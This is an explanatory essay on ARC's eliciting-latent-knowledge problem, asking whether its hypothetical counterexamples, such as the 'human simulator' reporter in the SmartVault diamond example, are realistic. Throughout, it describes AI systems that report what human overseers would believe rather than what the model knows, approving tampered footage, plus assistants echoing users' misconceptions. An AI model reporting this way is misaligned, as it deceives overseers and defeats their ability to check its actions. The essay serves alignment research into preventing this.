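# Were the counterexamples to eliciting-latent-knowledge proposals realistic?

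## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and what counts as a counterexample?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A trained model may have worked out more about the world than its ordinary output shows. For example, a model that predicts camera footage may have to work out that someone will tamper with the camera, but its output is only the predicted footage, which looks fine. Solving ELK would mean training the model to answer questions honestly about what it has worked out, including things its trainers cannot check.

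The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It considers a series of training methods that might solve the problem and rejects each one by describing a hypothetical AI on which the method would fail. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander warned lay readers that many of the objections would seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre. Whether the imagined AIs were realistic matters because ARC's case against each method rests on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on getting language models to behave as they would under better oversight, still explains the problem using the two imagined question-answerers that ARC described.

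### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. A camera watches the room, and the building has many sensors and actuators that could stop even sophisticated robbers. The owner doesn't know how to operate them, so an AI does.

The core of that AI is the *predictor*, which takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge them. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted video the judges should like. The whole procedure relies on videos of the diamond, and nobody checks the diamond itself.

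This works well until the search finds an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. In Alexander's version, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human rater sees a diamond and approves, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves who use photographs. Alexander stresses that the thief has not outwitted the AI, which might be able to stop him easily. The photograph produces the good-looking footage that training rewarded.

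More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them but don't rely on them, partly because a clever enough plan could defeat all the sensors at once, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against the security system is already in a bad position. They would rather ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after an intruder has cut the feed, something in its internal computation must reflect the cut feed. A truthful answer to "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" would let the owner reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

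For this they add a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor that uses its internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions people can answer with confidence. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, its actions are simple enough for a person to follow, and any tampering it attempts is blatant. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer truthfully in these cases will keep doing so when a much stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow what it does.

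### Two reporters with the same training score

To find out how that hope could fail, ARC had to say something definite about how the predictor and the human think. It assumed that both use a *Bayes net*, a graph in which each node is a variable and arrows run into it from the variables it depends on. Each node has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes the arrows come from). Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

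P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

*Inference* means fixing the observed nodes and computing what they imply for the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not believe that real models are tidy Bayes nets. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its announcement of a 2022 contest, describes Bayes nets as one test case among several, chosen because they make it possible to be precise.

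A small example shows the difficulty. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from ARC. The human's net has two nodes, one for what happened to the diamond and one for what the camera shows. The camera shows either an undisturbed diamond or something else. The human can also see the list of actuator commands, but it is too complicated to follow, so seeing it does not change their probabilities.

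| What happened | Human's probability beforehand | Chance that the camera shows an undisturbed diamond | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Visible theft | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft hidden by a perfect fake video | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Now the camera shows an undisturbed diamond. The products add up to 0.951, so the human's probability that the diamond is safe becomes 0.95/0.951, or about 99.9%, and the remaining 0.1% goes to hidden theft.

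The predictor's net is much more detailed. ARC suggests imagining a node for every position in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. Suppose a proposed action sequence would open a rear door and replace the live camera feed with a recording. The predictor might then assign probability 0.97 to the diamond being in a bag outside the building, while predicting that the camera will show it on its pedestal.

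One possible reporter, which ARC calls the *direct translator*, finds the diamond among the predictor's positions, checks which of the human's categories that location belongs to, and answers "stolen". Another, the *human simulator*, takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It runs the human's own inference on them, gets a 99.9% probability that the diamond is safe, and answers "safe", which is what the human would have concluded without it.

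| Situation | Camera shows | Human's label | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the door stays locked, nobody comes | Undisturbed diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond in plain view | Thief, then empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Later use: a recording replaces the live feed | Undisturbed diamond | None available | Safe | Stolen |

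Neither reporter makes a mistake on the training rows, so both have the same loss (the error score that training reduces) and the data don't favor either one. ARC claimed only that it was not obvious which one training would produce, and considered this enough to reject the method as it stood.

The human simulator's answer depends only on the observations and actions, while the direct translator's depends on the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that produce identical footage, one where the diamond sits on its pedestal and one where a thief has hacked the camera. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes only in the first.

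Making the imagined human more suspicious does not fix this. If the probability of a hidden theft rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and the probability of "safe" falls to 0.851, the human's confidence that the diamond is safe after seeing it on video drops to about 89%. But it drops equally when the video is genuine, so the reporter still answers "safe" whether the video is genuine or hides a theft.

### The builder and the breaker

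ARC describes its way of working as a game between two roles. The *builder* proposes training methods and the *breaker* tries to show how they could fail. The discussion of the SmartVault so far amounts to one round, which runs as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a description of how the predictor and the human reason. Here they use two different Bayes nets.
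3. The builder describes the reporter they would like to get in that test case, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker must find a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder must find a new strategy, though ARC would often first let the builder revise the description of the desired reporter. Arguments stay informal as long as both sides could make them precise on demand. The same researcher can play both parts. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends treating the game as cooperative, with each role mainly responsible for avoiding a different kind of error.

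Anyone who thinks a counterexample is unrealistic can object at step 5. The builder can press the breaker for details and look for a contradiction, or argue that the strategy would have led to the desired reporter after all. The contest announcement similarly let entrants argue that some features of ARC's test cases were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

Christiano's earlier post *My research methodology* contains a worked example of such an objection. It concerns imitative generalization, a proposal to search for changes to people's understanding of the world that would let them predict the data well themselves. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera data straight off the simulation, without learning how atoms relate to the things people care about. This story turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed low-level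 simulation of a world that contains the computer. He allowed himself "a temporary sigh of relief", but the difficulty returned when he revised the story so that the AI reasons in rough, high-level terms about some things while its model is still lower-level than the human one, or simply alien to it.

So catching the breaker in an inconsistency may not matter much if the breaker can easily fix it. Demski similarly argues that a single counterexample may be unlikely, but if the breaker could obviously produce many more of the same kind, together they may be too likely to dismiss.

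ARC required a test case to be consistent and physically possible, but not likely. The breaker still could not use every such case. For instance, Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana", because they expected realistic regularization (training pressure that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) to eliminate it. They considered the human simulator a more serious candidate because it is a natural way to reproduce human labels.

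### What the breaker has to show

To win with a counterexample, the breaker has to argue that the reporter gave a bad answer although the model knew better. A wrong answer alone is not enough, because the model might not know the right one or the question might be unclear. ARC splits what the breaker has to show into three conditions.

**The model understands the question** if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that might clarify the words. A model that can predict what people say about diamonds and about things being "still in the room" should know what "Is the diamond still in the room?" means.

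**Its answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should normally be about something concrete that a person can easily understand, and the situation should be a central example of it. For instance, swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a central case of robbery, while replacing its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years is not.

**The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its reporter answers that the event did not happen.

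ARC offers some further tests for the last condition, without claiming that they define knowledge. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is part of the reason the model predicts well. In the example, the model correctly forecasts that the camera will show an undisturbed diamond because its computation tracks the false feed. If the recording had not replaced the feed, the camera would have shown an open door and an intruder, and that forecast would have been badly wrong.

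There is a weaker case that the predictor knows where the diamond is. Once a recording replaces the camera feed, the pixels no longer depend on the diamond's location, so a predictor trained only to predict pixels might not work out where it is. The example stipulates that it knows. A breaker needs that stipulation if the right answer is meant to be "stolen", but not if the question is only whether the camera can be trusted. ARC prefers to argue such points case by case rather than wait for a formal definition of knowledge, which it does not expect until someone has solved ELK.

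ARC calls the restriction to plain factual questions "narrow" elicitation. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, Ajeya Cotra describes a robber who uses some complicated new technology to steal the diamond and hack the camera. People might never understand the method, but they can understand that the diamond is gone, so the case counts.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the limits of the narrow standard with a person whose neurons contain tiny machines. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, he says 7 because the machines nudged him. An AI that attributes this to randomness meets the narrow standard, since people expected no other explanation. When asked for the capital of France, he says Paris, but the machines have hollowed out the part of his brain that recalls facts and supplied the word themselves. An AI that says he answered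 because he learned it in school is unambiguously wrong, because people have a definite account of why someone says "Paris" and that account is false here.

ARC hopes that narrow questions will be enough for safety. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. People can leave the hard questions about what they ultimately want to their wiser future selves.

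Some participants in that discussion did not accept that the line was so clean. Ramana Kumar doubted that the diamond's presence in the room could be called unambiguous if people might be unable to find out. ARC replied that such cases are easy to construct, for example in a toy universe where it is known which features of the world give rise to beliefs about diamonds. It admitted that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" and was more comfortable using the notion to judge a particular counterexample than stating it formally. Charlie Steiner worried that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on the details of how people model the world, and that strong optimization would select for cases where those details matter.

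The reply seems good enough for judging counterexamples, since a diamond in a thief's bag is not a borderline case. Steiner's worry is more of a problem for a proposed solution, which would have to work even against a powerful search for borderline cases.

### The cost limit

A solution must also be *competitive*. ARC compares it with an "unaligned benchmark", the same AI trained in the ordinary way with no attempt to make it report what it knows. Training the solution may take only slightly more computation than training the benchmark, and ideally the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's. The finished model must also run in similar time and do its original job about as well. This matters because if AIs that act on incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them, and a safe version that needs far more computation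 may go unused.

This gives the breaker a second way to win, by showing that a method produces honest answers but costs too much. A natural proposal is to have AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned, so that they can recognize any tampering. ARC objects that training a model to predict may be much cheaper than training one that can also explain. For example, it thinks a model that could explain to a human why a particular protein folds as it does could plausibly cost far more than a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In that case, people would run out of budget before they caught up with the predictor. After that proposal, the human simulator in ARC's counterexamples imitates the best-informed person the budget can produce, rather than an ordinary person watching a video, and it fails only on tampering that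 even the best-informed person would miss.

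## Did a counterexample have to be likely, or only possible?

ARC required its imagined AIs to be consistent and physically possible, but many readers still objected that they were unrealistic. Even people who liked the work partly agreed. Holden Karnofsky, who entered ARC's 2022 contest and encouraged others to enter, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the task was to get an AI to tell the truth in "a contrived hypothetical situation".

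"Unrealistic" can mean at least four different things here, and a reply that deals with one of them may leave the others standing.

| Standard | What it asks of the imagined AI | What would defeat the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | The description contains no contradiction | A contradiction, such as a computer that simulates in full detail a world containing that same computer |
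| Plausible | The description also fits everything people know about the real world | A known fact that rules it out |
| Likely | Training would probably produce an AI like this | Evidence that training usually produces something else |
| Simplified stand-in | The AI shares a difficulty with the AIs people will really build, even if nobody will build this one | A reason why the difficulty goes away in the real ones |

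ARC's researchers set a very low bar for "plausible", which causes much of the confusion. In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls a failure story plausible when he sees no contradiction between it and anything he knows about the world, so plausible stories can differ greatly in likelihood. He thinks it pretty likely, though far from certain, that an AI trained to produce futures that look good to people will eventually learn to fake the footage. He calls his story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom much more exotic, and he included it partly to show how broadly he uses the word.

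When a story contradicts a clear assumption about reality that an alignment method might rely on, he would rather state the assumption openly and discard the stories that violate it. He also discards stories in which the model is too weak to speak a language or roughly understand what people want, since nobody needs to solve alignment for such a model.

One commenter on the post listed five increasingly strict standards a developer could apply to a method. The developer could be satisfied with a story about how the method works, or could look hard for failures and be satisfied if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. Stricter developers would require that no plausible failure remain, or that no logically and physically possible failure remain. The strictest would also want a written argument that the method won't fail, built from concrete premises that are each very likely true. The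 commenter guessed that Christiano wanted no plausible failure to remain. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between "plausible" and "possible" here. He thought of plausibility as a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line, as long as the best remaining failure story kept getting less plausible.

Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to make him give up on an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, and admitted that this was a low bar. This standard puts the burden of proof on the builder. Researchers know little about how a future AI will reason, so they can rarely prove a story about its reasoning implausible. In practice, a story counts as plausible unless someone has shown it to be impossible.

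### ARC's reply to its own question

Right after describing a predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net, Christiano and colleagues ask, "Isn't this oversimplified and unrealistic?" They agree that no real model would be so tidy. It might use simple heuristics or correlations, keep different kinds of models for different situations, reason deductively, learn while it runs, or use algorithms nobody has thought of. They keep the test case anyway, for these reasons:

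1. Bayes nets seem a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, and a predictor built on one is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. If the predictor happens to work this way, however unlikely that is, the training strategy is not allowed to fail.
2. A realistic, messy predictor will probably use something similar alongside its other methods, so any solution will probably have to cope with the difficulties of the Bayes net anyway.
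3. ARC considered a number of other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.
4. It would be odd for a reporter to work on realistic predictors and fail on this one. Nothing about a Bayes net seems to force a reporter to lie, and the direct translator shows what an honest reporter could do there.
5. Messiness should not make an honest reporter easier to train, and may make it harder.

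The claim that a strategy must work for every possible predictor is a decision about what counts as a solution, so no discovery about neural networks could refute it. But it only supports the conclusion that a rejected strategy does not solve ELK for every possible predictor. Concluding that the strategy would fail on an AI that people will actually build requires the other claims, which are predictions. In 2021 ARC supported those predictions with arguments and postponed experiments until it had found an approach that handled all the simple cases it could think of.

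The evidence from other test cases is weaker than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's authors, said in the online discussion that her two co-authors checked each strategy against a bank of counterexamples in which the human and the predictor think in different ways. In one, the AI deduces conclusions from a set of axioms. But she said all of these cases were simple in the same way as the Bayes net, so they show that the problem isn't specific to Bayes nets but not that it persists in a predictor that isn't simple.

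ARC wanted to establish that a reporter that fails in the simple case also fails in the realistic one. Arguing that it would be odd for a reporter to work on realistic predictors and fail on the simple one adds less than it seems to, because "if it works in the realistic case, it works in the simple one" is logically the same statement. The real support is that an honest answer is available in the simple case, so if a method misses it, the reason can't be that none exists.

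### Do neural networks, or people, reason with Bayes nets?

John Maxwell, a contest entrant, took the objection most literally. Commenting on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its report, he noted that the report discusses Bayes nets learned by gradient descent. This is the usual way to train neural networks, and it changes a model's numbers a little at a time to reduce its loss. After a quick search, Maxwell concluded that people don't often train Bayes nets this way, and he could not tell whether anyone had used the method to learn which nodes to connect.

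He was doubtful because the probabilities in a net's tables can change by small amounts, but an arrow between two nodes is either there or not. Three labelled nodes allow 25 arrangements of arrows without a loop, and ten allow more than four quintillion. Gradient descent has no obvious way to move through these arrangements in small steps.

An ARC author replied that ARC was imagining an ordinary neural network whose internal computation happened to carry out, or approximate, inference in a learned model of the world, and that nobody was proposing to train a Bayes net itself. He did not think even such a network was "a particularly realistic possibility", but if a method fails in a case this simple, it seems likely to fail in messier, realistic ones.

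So Maxwell's technical point misses ARC's argument, but the reply is a useful concession. ARC was claiming only that part of a predictor might work like a Bayes net and that this simplified version could represent the rest, not that a whole predictor would probably work this way.

Another commenter pointed out that ARC also assumed that humans reason with a Bayes net, and that the report defended this assumption for AIs but not for people. Cotra answered that she saw it as an extension of the worst-case approach, since people could conceivably reason that way and nobody would want alignment to fail if they did. She added that some human thinking probably does resemble inference on a Bayes net.

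The commenter then asked whether this was a worst case at all, since a method that works in the worst case works in every case, but one that works for Bayes nets might still fail for some other kind of mind. Cotra agreed that passing this test would not be enough. The Bayes net is only the breaker's current move in the builder and breaker's game. If the builder finds a strategy that handles it, the breaker can propose a more complicated case, and ARC hopes that after many rounds the breaker will run out of cases.

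The worst-case defense applies less well to people than to AIs. Nobody knows how a future predictor will reason, so it makes sense to demand a method that covers many possibilities. People already exist, so a method only has to work for them, not for every creature that could have existed in their place.

Mark Xu, the report's third author, gave a better answer in the same discussion. He did not think real people were likely to use Bayes nets. He assumed they did because the assumption gives a clear picture of what a solution should look like, and because he knew of no concrete model of human reasoning on which ARC's arguments fail. He also offered to restate, in a more general form, any argument that seemed to depend on the assumption. To answer him, a critic has to name a feature of human thinking that would make a rejected strategy work.

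### When failure in a simple case carries over

These replies rely mainly on the inference that a proposal that fails in a simple case will also fail in messy ones. In *My research methodology*, Christiano admits that his stories involve networks that learn something like "simulate physics at a low level" or "deduce what follows from these axioms", which no network would learn in practice. But he expects powerful models to do things that resemble logical deduction, modeling physics, and revising probabilities in light of evidence. He has not seen any alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated, and he doubts that a technique that fails on simple thinking will succeed on complicated thinking.

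He also gives a reason to think complexity hurts. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, such as a few neurons that are easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part.

This remark also shows where the step can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor has a hundred parts, each readable or not independently of the others. If each has a 95% chance of being readable, the chance that all of them are is about 0.6%. If each has only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one is readable is about 99.4%. A safety method that needs every part to be readable will do worse as the predictor grows. But a method that needs only one readable sign that something has cut the camera feed could fail on a small, tidy predictor and succeed on a large, messy one.

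It would still have to pick out the right sign, and training that rewards the AI for good-looking footage might favor plans that leave no such sign. The example shows only that messiness can sometimes help. Whether it does depends on what the method requires from the predictor.

The step can also fail because real people's thinking includes things that a Bayes net leaves out. A strategy that exploits those things could fail on a human who is only a fixed Bayes net and still succeed with real people. Cotra saw no obvious way for a builder to do this. Christiano thought a builder quite likely would propose something of the kind, and considered it legitimate. Several of ARC's own proposals already did, for instance by imagining people who learn new things about the world through experiments. Christiano expected few surprises of this kind, and thought that an algorithm that worked for Bayes-net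 humans would work for a very broad range of others.

The counterexamples are also weak where they depend on quantities. Some strategies add a penalty that favors simple or fast reporters, and their success depends on which is penalized more, the direct translator or the human simulator. In a made-up predictor, the breaker chooses how complex or slow each reporter is. A failure there shows that the direct translator could be penalized more, but not that it will be in a trained network.

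For the plain strategy of training on easy questions, though, the step looks sound. ARC used two Bayes nets to describe the direct translator and the human simulator, but the translator and the simulator would fit correct labels equally well whatever goes on inside the predictor. This doesn't settle which of them training would produce.

### Why one failure was enough

One contest participant, who later reviewed the report, found the worst-case standard strange. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how likely they are to reduce the chance of misalignment than to reject each one after a single failure. The reviewer asked what ELK would look like in scenarios of medium difficulty, and whether ARC could say that a proposal improved the odds of getting the direct translator by, for example, 2%. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI in two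 years and still had no worst-case solution.

In ARC's game, one counterexample is enough to rule out a method, so the result doesn't show how often the method fails. If one method failed on a tenth of the predictors that training might produce and another failed on six tenths, the game would treat them the same. A developer who had to deploy something next month would want to know which one failed less often.

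When ARC rejected a method, it meant that the method did not solve the problem as ARC had set it, not that the method was useless. Christiano and colleagues write that even some of the simplest approaches seem likely to play a role in a practical attempt at alignment today.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives timing as its main reason for focusing on the worst case. The worry is that a method that works on AIs of roughly human ability may stop working soon after they pass that level, especially if it relies on AIs being unable to outsmart people. There might be little warning and no time to develop a replacement, particularly if progress is fast. The report also expects worst-case research to be quicker, because a researcher can test an idea against a simple imagined case without waiting for an experiment.

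Part of the worry is that the SmartVault searches for plans that score well, and a false "safe" makes a bad plan score well. If the reporter is wrong about one plan in a million, the search may well find that plan, so a low failure rate across *plans* is not very reassuring.

The same argument doesn't apply to kinds of *predictor*. Ordinary training selects predictors for forecasting well, not for making the reporter fail, so the probability of each kind matters and the reviewer's request for rankings is reasonable. ARC has to answer either that nobody can estimate those probabilities yet or that a solution covering all the cases is within reach.

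In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He argued that even a failed search would probably produce simple "hard cases" in which misalignment feels inevitable. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theory and applied work to go on in parallel. This partly answers the reviewer's question about short timelines.

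His optimism comes from an intuition that he explained in the comments with a computer security example. Suppose unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record every keystroke and send the recording to a stranger. He thinks people should be able to write software that prevents this, however the mathematics of compression turns out. He has the same intuition about preventing an AI from deceiving its makers.

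Another commenter used bridges as an analogy. Most physically possible bridge designs would fall down, but you could reliably win money betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. The number of possible designs that fail is little guide to how the designs people build will perform. Someone replied that the analogy relies on a person being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do that for powerful AI. Both points seem partly right. A list of possible failures doesn't show how likely failure is, but a forecast based on past engineering needs a working design to start from.

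The most serious criticism of ARC's approach came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He worried that ARC's imagined AIs were not strange enough. He suggested that an AI's abilities might suddenly jump for reasons other than gradient descent, much as human technology grew out of accumulated culture rather than genes. The AI's concepts might then change too quickly for any reporter to follow.

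Christiano replied that it is productive to find the hardest concrete difficulties researchers can understand and try to make progress on those. In their daily work, he said, ARC's researchers wrote down particular ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as through an accurate causal model of the world, longer chains of valid deduction, or continued trial and error in a new environment. They then asked whether a proposed safety method would extend along with those abilities, and added any gap to their list of problems. He found Soares's argument too vague to use in this way because it did not describe what the AI would be computing or why the reporter would lose track of it.

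Another participant objected that this approach assumes the hard part of the problem is easy to state, and that it would produce methods that don't address dangers nobody has thought of. Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formalized, as long as people can discuss examples of it and explain why they make particular methods fail. He compared the objection to telling a cryptographer not to bother with man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an eavesdropper secretly relays messages between two people, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He conceded that a good argument that every plan must fail, with no concrete story of how, would be a problem for his method, but he had not yet seen one that persuaded him.

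This dispute matters less for the rejected strategies. Soares's worry is a reason to distrust even a strategy that passes all of ARC's tests, so it doesn't make the strategies in the 2021 report, which all failed, any more trustworthy.

### Does the predictor know the truth?

A counterexample also depends on the predictor knowing the right answer, which the SmartVault story simply stipulates.

In an exchange about how complicated a direct translator might have to be, an ARC author offered the working definition that a model "knows" a variable's value when it behaves differently depending on that value in order to get a lower loss. By this definition, a predictor that only forecasts pixels may know about a false camera feed without knowing where the diamond is.

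The same author admitted that "knowledge" was not well defined and said this was the main gap in the definition of ELK itself. The other participant was already looking for a definition, since a good one might lead fairly directly to a solution, and the ARC author agreed that this was a good reason to try. He also noted that arguments that ELK is *impossible* often rely on murky cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows. The vagueness of "knowledge" therefore weakens ARC's objections to particular strategies less than it would weaken a proof that no strategy could work.

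*Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, builds on this gap. In its main example, a plan permanently tampers with every sensor so that each receives what it would have received if the vault had done nothing. The write-up calls this "going into the matrix".

A predictor that models the plan no longer needs to track the real diamond, because that diamond's position will never again affect what the sensors show. It still has to track the fake diamond in the footage, which behaves just as the real one would have if left alone. So a "lazy" predictor could save computation by using its one diamond variable for the fake. A perfect direct translator would then look up that variable and answer that the real diamond is in the vault, whether or not a thief has taken it.

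The write-up claims only that such a predictor doesn't look impossible, predicts accurately and is somewhat more efficient, not that it is probable. ARC applied the same low standard to counterexamples against its own strategies.

The owner could instead ask whether someone has tampered with the sensors. The lazy predictor can be lazy only if it knows about the tampering, so an honest reporter should report it. That question may not work in a second example, where the plan builds a child AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child AI will do, but it can predict that the camera will keep showing the diamond, much as a chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can predict defeat without predicting the moves. Since the predictor doesn't need to work out *how* the footage stays normal, it may have no variable for tampering. The owner would then have to ask whether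 the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. The write-up raises the concern that there may be many more cases like this, each needing a less obvious question.

A commenter replied that an AI can't use a fact it doesn't know to betray anyone. The answer was that one part of the system might know what another part doesn't. The planner, which chooses the actions, could be preparing something that the predictor never works out. The commenter agreed that a separate planner would be dangerous, since it knows how and why it picked its actions, just as a plagiarist knows things about an essay that a reader can't easily detect. He preferred a single network in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, so that the reporter can access whatever the planner knows. The write-up's author accepted that the examples would not apply to such a system, and concluded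 that they show a difficulty for ELK when the reporter can't access the planner.

In the simplest version of the SmartVault, though, the diamond may be gone without any part of the system having worked that out. A search that tries action sequences and keeps the one with the best score can find such a plan without representing why it scores well. The reporter's false answer is then not a counterexample under ARC's conditions, because the model doesn't know the true one. The owner has still lost the diamond, so this limits how much a solution to ELK would achieve, but it doesn't make ARC's counterexamples less fair. In the matrix case, asking ARC's preferred question, whether the camera shows what is really in the room, would still expose the plan.

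Derek Shiller, another contest entrant, granted that the AI knows the truth but doubted that a reporter could find it, because an AI may represent many things that it doesn't believe. To protect the diamond, it might keep track of what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what some later observer would conclude. It might even model the conclusions of an imaginary superintelligent AI with access to the same sensors. If one of these observers nearly always agrees with the AI during training, a reporter could learn to report that observer's opinion instead of the AI's, and nobody would notice until the two disagreed.

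The AI's opinions might also be spread over several specialized parts, with no single part holding the overall view. A reporter could do well in training by repeating the opinion of one part that is usually right.

Shiller's other worry is that an AI may hold some beliefs without explicitly representing them, so the reporter would have to infer them from what the AI does represent. Film viewers do this easily when they work out that a few hours have passed between two scenes. But a student who skipped several chapters does something similar to fill the gaps in a book report, and an untrustworthy reporter might do the same. It isn't obvious how to train a reporter to make the first kind of inference but not the second.

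Shiller called these challenges somewhat speculative but defended them because ARC wanted a solution for the worst case. They at least arise naturally from making the predictor more realistic, since an AI that deals with people will often need to model their beliefs. In ARC's simple example, the predictor's Bayes net holds one set of probabilities about the world, and the direct translator just has to translate them. If an AI also models many other minds, there are more wrong things the reporter could translate, so in this respect the simple example makes honest reporting look easier than it would be.

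## Would training produce a reporter that simulates human judgment?

ARC rejected the strategy of simply training on easy questions, but Christiano and colleagues call the hope behind it "prima facie plausible". How realistic the human simulator is therefore depends on whether training is more likely to produce it or an honest reporter, and there are arguments for both.

### Labels record what people believe

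The simplest reason to expect the human simulator is that people produced the labels, so a reporter that reproduces their judgments fits every label, including the wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people label 10,000 videos and tampering fools them in 20. Each reporter gives 99.9% probability to whatever answer it chooses. Under the usual scoring rule, an answer that contradicts the label then costs −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, and an answer that matches it costs almost nothing. The direct translator answers "stolen" in the 20 cases where the label is "safe", so it loses about 138 in total, and the human simulator loses almost nothing. A trainer can add a penalty that favors the direct translator, but it will only decide the matter if

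advantage from the penalty > number of copied mistakes × cost of each mistake

Only systematic mistakes count here. If a labeller sometimes hits the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict it and both lose equally.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had treated this as the central difficulty in an earlier essay. He argued that the best possible predictor of a set of labels will always model the person who assigned them. He seemed tentatively hopeful that the machine learning of the time could handle this, but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI.

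Christiano and colleagues treated data errors as a secondary problem. With perfect labels, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, but the two reporters are then tied, so training could still find the wrong one. A method that favored the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some small number of mistakes. They thought it made little sense to worry about the error rate before knowing how many mistakes such a method could tolerate.

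They also thought trainers had good ways to reduce the errors:

- **Score approval instead of imitation.** An answer costs 1 if a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative answer, and 0 otherwise. A person who is merely unsure then no longer punishes an honest answer.
- **Train an AI critic to raise doubts.** The critic points out how the person might be mistaken, and if doubt remains the person makes no judgment. An AI that can predict both the truth and the person's opinion should find this fairly easy, though a sophisticated enough one might talk people into doubting anything.
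- **Look again at surprising examples.** If a handful of labels decide which reporter training finds, trainers can search for the labels with the most influence on questions where the two reporters disagree, then recheck them or throw them out.
- **Use fewer labels.** If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors at all. But some ways of learning from less data could themselves favor the human simulator.

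ARC considered a case in which a billion labels contain no confident mistakes, and thought this might be achievable with enough care. This is more believable for the SmartVault, where trainers can choose scenes that are easy to judge, than for the feedback that shapes ordinary AI assistants. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, point out that assistants tend to agree with a user's misconceptions, probably because their training relied too heavily on human feedback. So at least the general kind of failure, in which a model learns to give answers that please people instead of true ones, is real.

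### What can be proved about it

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the arguments from mistaken labels and from tied scores into theorems. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for decisions and for utility, the score that training tries to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that whoever makes the decision can see that variable.

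The running example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers see the same reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the training score cannot depend directly on it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the AI's own model. An AI with a poor model of the weather can therefore be honest but wrong. They prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones once an AI is capable enough and has enough information. This looks encouraging because it suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers.

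The trouble is that an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. The theorems cover two situations:

| Evaluator's record | Result |
|---|---|
| Makes mistakes during training, and the pattern behind them is learnable | Every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator |
| Makes no mistakes during training, but would make some elsewhere | Training may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent |

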